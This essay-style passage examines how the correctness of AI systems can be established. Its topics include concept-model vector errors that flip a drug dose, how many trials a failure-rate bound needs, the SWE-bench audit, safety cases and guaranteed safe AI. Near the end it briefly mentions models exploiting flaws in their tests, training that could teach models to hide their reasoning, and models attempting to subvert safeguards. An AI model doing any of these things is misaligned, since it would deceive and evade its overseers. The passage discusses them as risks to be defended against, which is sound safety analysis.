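The blog post *Large Concept Models (LCMs) in High-Precision Use Cases Might Draw Huge Limitations* (2025) reports that Meta found the most fragile items were mainly "hyperlinks, references, unique ids, code-switched or numerical entries". The similarity measure may understate the danger of errors in doses, since a text that says 400 instead of 40 can still count as very similar.

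Dragunov and colleagues tested the whole process on a task that requires finding a number in a long text and reproducing it exactly. Their model, which also predicts SONAR vectors, succeeded 21.6% of the time. Training the decoder as well raised this to 41%, so a good part of the failures came from turning vectors back into text.

### Nearby vectors with opposite meanings

The case for reasoning over concepts is that ideas are more stable than words. If a predicted vector is slightly off, the decoder should produce a paraphrase, and the reasoning should still hold. This assumes that nearby vectors have equivalent meanings.

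In SONAR's own evaluation, a program took a sentence in another language and looked for the English sentence with the nearest vector. It picked the wrong one 1.4% of the time, averaged over 200 languages. The error rate rose to 15.2% in a harder version, where the English sentences included altered copies with a different number, a different name or a changed causal relation. SONAR is therefore good at telling apart sentences on different subjects, but it makes about ten times as many errors when the alternatives differ in one detail that makes them false.

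Training for exact reproduction does not solve the problem. When Duquenne and colleagues gave full weight to reproducing the input, the round-trip score rose to 94.6 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs to 100, compared with 41.7 for the final SONAR. But the error rate on the harder search test rose to 65.7%. (BLEU also marks down correct paraphrases, so 41.7 does not mean that most of the meaning was lost.)

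Regression makes the problem worse because it penalises a predicted vector for its distance from the correct one, regardless of meaning. Suppose the vector for "She must not exceed 40 mg a day" is 0.3 from the correct vector, and the vector for "She should take more than 40 mg a day" is 0.1 from it. The penalties are the squared distances, 0.09 and 0.01, so training penalises the safe paraphrase nine times as heavily as the dangerous reversal.

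No encoder can make every small change to a vector harmless. Along a straight line from a vector that decodes to "should not take the dose" to one that decodes to "should take the dose", the vector changes smoothly, but the text can change only in jumps. At some point the text stops forbidding the dose, and two vectors on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together. A better encoder can only keep such boundaries far from the vectors the model is likely to predict.

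### SONAR-LLM and other successors

SONAR-LLM, by Dragunov and colleagues, still predicts a vector, but its training runs that vector through the decoder and penalises wrong words instead of distance from the correct vector. A missing "not" then counts as an error even if the two vectors are very close. The researchers trained versions of four designs on short children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the continuations. The figures are for the largest versions, and higher is better.

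| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | about 6.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Meta's diffusion design | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Meta's regression design | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

SONAR-LLM performed much better than Meta's designs but worse than the ordinary model. In one of its published stories, a girl puts a cake in the oven and, when it is done, takes it "out of the house". The sentence is grammatical, but "house" should be "oven". On news summaries, SONAR-LLM's ROUGE-L score was fairly close to the ordinary model's on one dataset (18.5 against 20.2) and further behind on another (15.5 against 19.3).

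Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) worked on the encoder instead. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, they trained OmniSONAR, a successor to SONAR, partly on deliberately altered sentences that it had to keep apart from the correct translations. It covers more than 4,200 language varieties as well as code and mathematics, and it halved the previous best error rate for finding translations in the 200 languages of the standard test. This directly addresses the weakness in the premise, but it lowers an error rate without putting a limit on it. Spectrum, a language model that reads OmniSONAR vectors and was trained only on English text, scored 61% on a multilingual reading test, which the researchers describe as a 16% improvement over Llama 3.2 3B.

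Other designs keep a token-level model and add a layer of concepts inside it. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* describes a model that learns where one concept ends and the next begins, and reports an average improvement of 2.69% on 12 tests with about 34% less computation. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) found that its model's advantage over a comparison model grew as the training texts got longer, from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Keeping the tokens may help such models copy a number exactly, but they learn their concepts in training, and a concept need not match a readable sentence.

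### Checking has to wait for the text

A logic solver can reject a bad inference because its rules apply to the form of each statement. The SONAR vector for "no yumpus is cold" has no separate part that stands for "no", and there are no established rules for deciding whether one vector follows from two others. A checker therefore has to work on the decoded sentences, which are in ordinary language, like a reasoning model's trace.

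The model also reasons with the vectors rather than the decoded text. Barrault and colleagues point out that the same sequence of vectors can be decoded into several languages without running the concept model again, so the model does not need the text to continue. If the decoder drops a "not", the following sentences may agree with the vector but contradict the decoded text. Comparing versions in two languages, such as English and Finnish, wouldn't reliably reveal a mistake, because an error in the vector would affect both.

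One partial check is to encode the decoded text again and see whether the result matches the original vector. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) used this kind of consistency to build a detector of decoding errors, which they describe as accurate, and found that some of the vector's 1,024 numbers are especially sensitive to small disturbances. The detector might catch a garbled dose. But if the concept model predicts a clear vector for "She should take more than 40 mg a day", the decoded sentence can match that vector exactly when encoded again and still be wrong.

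No published work appears to guarantee that large concept models produce correct outputs. To derive such a guarantee from the vectors, a researcher would have to show that every vector within some distance of the right one decodes to a sentence with the same meaning, and that the model's prediction always falls within that distance. The second condition already assumes that the model is approximately right.

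A developer can still put a sound checker after the decoder. For example, a program could compare the dose in the finished summary with the limit in the patient's record and block the summary if they differ. The guarantee would cover only that number, and it would be the same if an ordinary language model had written the summary.

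## The evidence a reliability claim would need

A program that compares the dose in a summary with the limit in a patient's record supports one narrow claim, but developers and users usually want broader ones. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. The table applies these three requirements to four common claims.

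| Claim | Specification | Proof or test | Assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always correct" | A precise rule for right outputs on every input covered | A proof about the system, or a sound checker on every released output | The rule matches what users want; the proof checker and hardware work | One wrong output in the range covered |
| "Wrong at most once in a thousand uses" | A rule for what counts as wrong, and a description of the uses | About 3,000 uses without an error | The uses are independent and representative; the system stays the same; the marking is right | Seven or more errors in 3,000 new uses |
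| "More reliable than the previous model" | The same tasks and marking for both models | Both models attempt every task, several times | The tasks resemble future ones, and neither model trained on them | The older model does clearly better on new tasks |
| "Its concepts mean what they say" | An expert's definition of each concept | Expert labels on new inputs, leakage measures and detector swaps | The experts are right; the inputs include unusual combinations | A new background changes the value for "hooked beak" |

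Comparing two models can take fewer tasks than measuring how often either one fails, because only the tasks where their results differ matter. Suppose a new model and an old one get different results on 20 of 1,000 tasks. If they were equally reliable, each would be equally likely to win each of those 20, and the new model would win 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Fifteen wins are good evidence that the new model is better, but both models might still fail on a third of the tasks.

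### How many trials a failure rate takes

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability $p$, independently of the other uses. The probability of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, since any system with a higher failure rate would have a clean record less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

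$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Uses needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion |

If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, and checking 300,000 takes more than twelve years of full-time work.

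A system usually has to fail much less often than the claim allows to pass the test. One that fails once in 2,000 uses meets the one-in-a-thousand claim but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a system that fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance is 74%. Between one and six failures in 3,000 trials would neither establish the claim nor refute it at the usual 5% level. A developer who plans to allow one failure needs about 4,740 trials to establish the claim.

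Anyone who claims that a system is reliable also has to report every test they ran. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-trial test without a failure. Over 20 such tests, each with new questions, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once, and an advertisement that mentioned only a passed test would be misleading.

### Targets in aviation and industry

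Some industries need much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues give the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For SIL 4, the strictest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, they give a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. That is the strict end of the SIL 4 range for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, which runs from one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. Both targets apply only to dangerous failures, not to ordinary wrong answers.

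A test rig that simulates one emergency a minute could run 300,000 of them in about seven months. Testing to the aviation target is not feasible, because it would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Even a thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around this problem. They considered software that must have no more than a $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ probability of failing on a mission of one to ten hours. One approach is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend. They found that this still requires an excessive amount of testing. Intuitively, a drop from one failure in a hundred hours to one in ten thousand is weak evidence that the rate will reach one in a billion.

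Separate teams could also write several versions of a program, so that if one fails, another can still work. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, independently, they fail together once in ten billion. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together once in ten million, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. A tester would need the same impossible number of trials as before to confirm the rate of joint failure.

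Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record allows someone to predict. Suppose an engineer has no prior information about a system's hourly failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that she should assign to another $t$ hours without one is

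$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The first factor in the integral describes how plausible each failure rate is after the clean record, and the second is the chance that the system runs $t$ more hours without a failure at that rate. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another thousand. She would need a clean record of 99,000 hours for that chance to reach 99%. The same record justifies more confidence only if she already had good reason to trust the system, such as a proof about its design.

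Later work did not remove the difficulty. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for SIL 4 systems, while another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

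A developer can still test whether a reasoning model fails at most once in a thousand uses, but a claim of one failure in a billion has to rest mainly on evidence other than tests.

### What breaks the calculation

The $3/n$ limit fails if the test cases differ from the cases the system handles in use, much as conformal prediction fails without exchangeable cases. Suppose a developer tests an agent only on tasks that take a few minutes, and it completes all 3,000 without a failure. In use, 2% of its tasks run for hours, and it fails on a tenth of those. These long tasks alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit the test appeared to establish.

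OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a real model. During internal use, a long-running model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and concluded that an evaluation should match real use in both the kinds of task and their length. Tests built from past failures help show whether a repair worked, but they are not a random sample of future uses, so the $3/n$ formula doesn't apply to them.

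A test can also contain fewer independent trials than it appears to. If a developer runs 300 questions ten times each and the model always repeats its answer, the test has 300 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives far too low an estimate of the chance that they all fail.

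Updates are a problem because the evidence applies only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. If a hospital can check 1,000 answers a month and the model changes every month, no version will reach 3,000 trials. A sound checker avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

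The limit also depends on how many errors the answer key catches. If the key misses a random half of a model's errors, 3,000 trials with no detected errors support a limit of only 0.2%. If it misses a random share $m$ of the errors, the limit becomes $3/(n(1-m))$. If the key always misses a certain kind of error, no number of clean trials limits how often the model makes it.

Reports of failures in use can't replace a test unless someone also counts the uses. Ten reported errors could come from a thousand answers or from a billion. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use collections of incidents to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates.

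### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time among the most widely used benchmarks for AI programming. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a software project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic tests then check whether the change works.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the benchmark had flawed tests and that some of its content had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

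That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly could have scored as low as 84%. Flawed tests are probably less common among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had chosen to review tasks that models tended to fail.

Flawed tests lower a good model's score, while leaked tasks let a model score well by recalling a solution. If a leaked task's test accepts only the original programmer's version of a fix, a model that remembers that version passes, while a model that works out a different correct fix fails. A higher score may then reflect better memory rather than better programming, which undermines both comparisons between models and estimates of how often each one fails.

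OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Moving to new tasks helps with leakage for a while, but scores on any replacement are still reliable only if its tests accept every right solution and the models have not seen the tasks.

### Safety cases

A single test rarely covers everything a claim depends on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how to combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

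The argument starts from a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Suppose a hospital claims that its system releases a summary with a wrong dose limit at most once in a thousand times. A program reads the limit from each summary and blocks the summary if it differs from the patient's record. The claim then needs three supports:

1. The comparison program is sound. A proof can establish this.
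2. The limit in the patient's record is wrong at most once in 2,000 times. The hospital can have pharmacists check a random sample of records.
3. The program misreads the limit in a summary at most once in 2,000 times. People can test this on real summaries.

A wrong limit gets through only if the record is wrong or the program misreads the summary, so the two rates add up to at most one in a thousand. Testing each rate at 95% confidence would take about 6,000 error-free trials, but the two bounds would then hold together with only 90% confidence. For 95% overall, each bound needs 97.5% confidence, which takes about 7,400 trials. Laying the argument out this way makes it easier to criticise. For example, a reviewer might ask about summaries that omit the limit, which the three supports don't cover.

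*Safety Cases* (2024) applies the method to advanced AI. The developer lists unacceptable outcomes, argues that each part of the system is unlikely to cause one, and then considers how the parts could cause one together. A flow chart in goal structuring notation shows how the claims connect, and the developer can attach a probability to each claim and combine them. If several of these probabilities are guesses, the combined figure is also a guess.

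On 29 September 2026, after several incidents with its agents, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their measures for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should review training data both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and run a monitor that can pause training. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

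OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list of precautions is good but doubts that doing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. To turn the list into an argument for safety, OpenAI would have to show how much each precaution reduces the risk and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

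By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an outside organisation, Apollo Research, will assess four of the supporting claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute that claim. The safety cases concern harmful behaviour, so even a convincing one would not show that a model's answers are correct.

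### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want much of this argument to be mathematical. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, requires a world model of the system's surroundings, a specification, and a verifier whose proofs people can audit. Each of these can cause problems, even in a simple example.

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that adds $u$ milligrams of a drug to a patient's blood every hour. The body removes a share $k$ of the drug each hour, so the amount changes from $x$ to $(1-k)x + u$. The world model is this equation plus the assumption that $k$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The specification is that the amount must stay between 25 mg, below which the drug doesn't work, and 50 mg, above which it is dangerous.

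A steady rate of 10 mg an hour meets the specification. If the amount is at most 50, the next amount is at most $0.8 \times 50 + 10 = 50$. If it is at least 25, the next is at least $0.6 \times 25 + 10 = 25$. So an amount that starts between the limits stays there at every hourly reading. A verifier can check these two calculations regardless of how the AI system chose the rate.

The world model may be wrong. In a patient with poor kidneys, $k$ might be 0.1, and the amount would rise from 50 to 55 mg in the next hour even though the proof contains no mistake. A modeller can allow for this without simulating the whole body, by choosing a range for $k$ wide enough to include every patient. But if $k$ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, staying under the upper limit requires a rate of at most 5 mg and staying above the lower limit requires at least 10 mg, so no fixed rate works. The pump would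 have to measure each patient's response, and the proof would then depend on the sensor as well. A cautious world model can therefore make a guarantee safer but impossible to meet. Nobody knows how to write a world model that is both cautious enough and useful for an agent that deals with people and the internet.

The specification may leave out something that matters. The pump could keep the dose within its limits while the patient reacts badly to another drug. Supporters can reply that a partial specification is still worth proving, and that people can review a short list of limits more easily than a network's weights. This works when experts agree on the limits, as they may for a dose, but not for vague requirements such as "harmless advice". AI systems could help draft specifications, but people would still have to check them.

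The verifier may not need to prove anything about the network itself, which matters because the main objection to verification is that modern networks are far too large to prove much about. In the pump example, if a small program passes on a rate of 10 mg and blocks everything else, the proof needs only that program and the world model. But this depends on knowing that a rule about each hour's rate keeps the patient safe indefinitely, and nobody has a comparable rule for most tasks that agents perform. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. They found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness.
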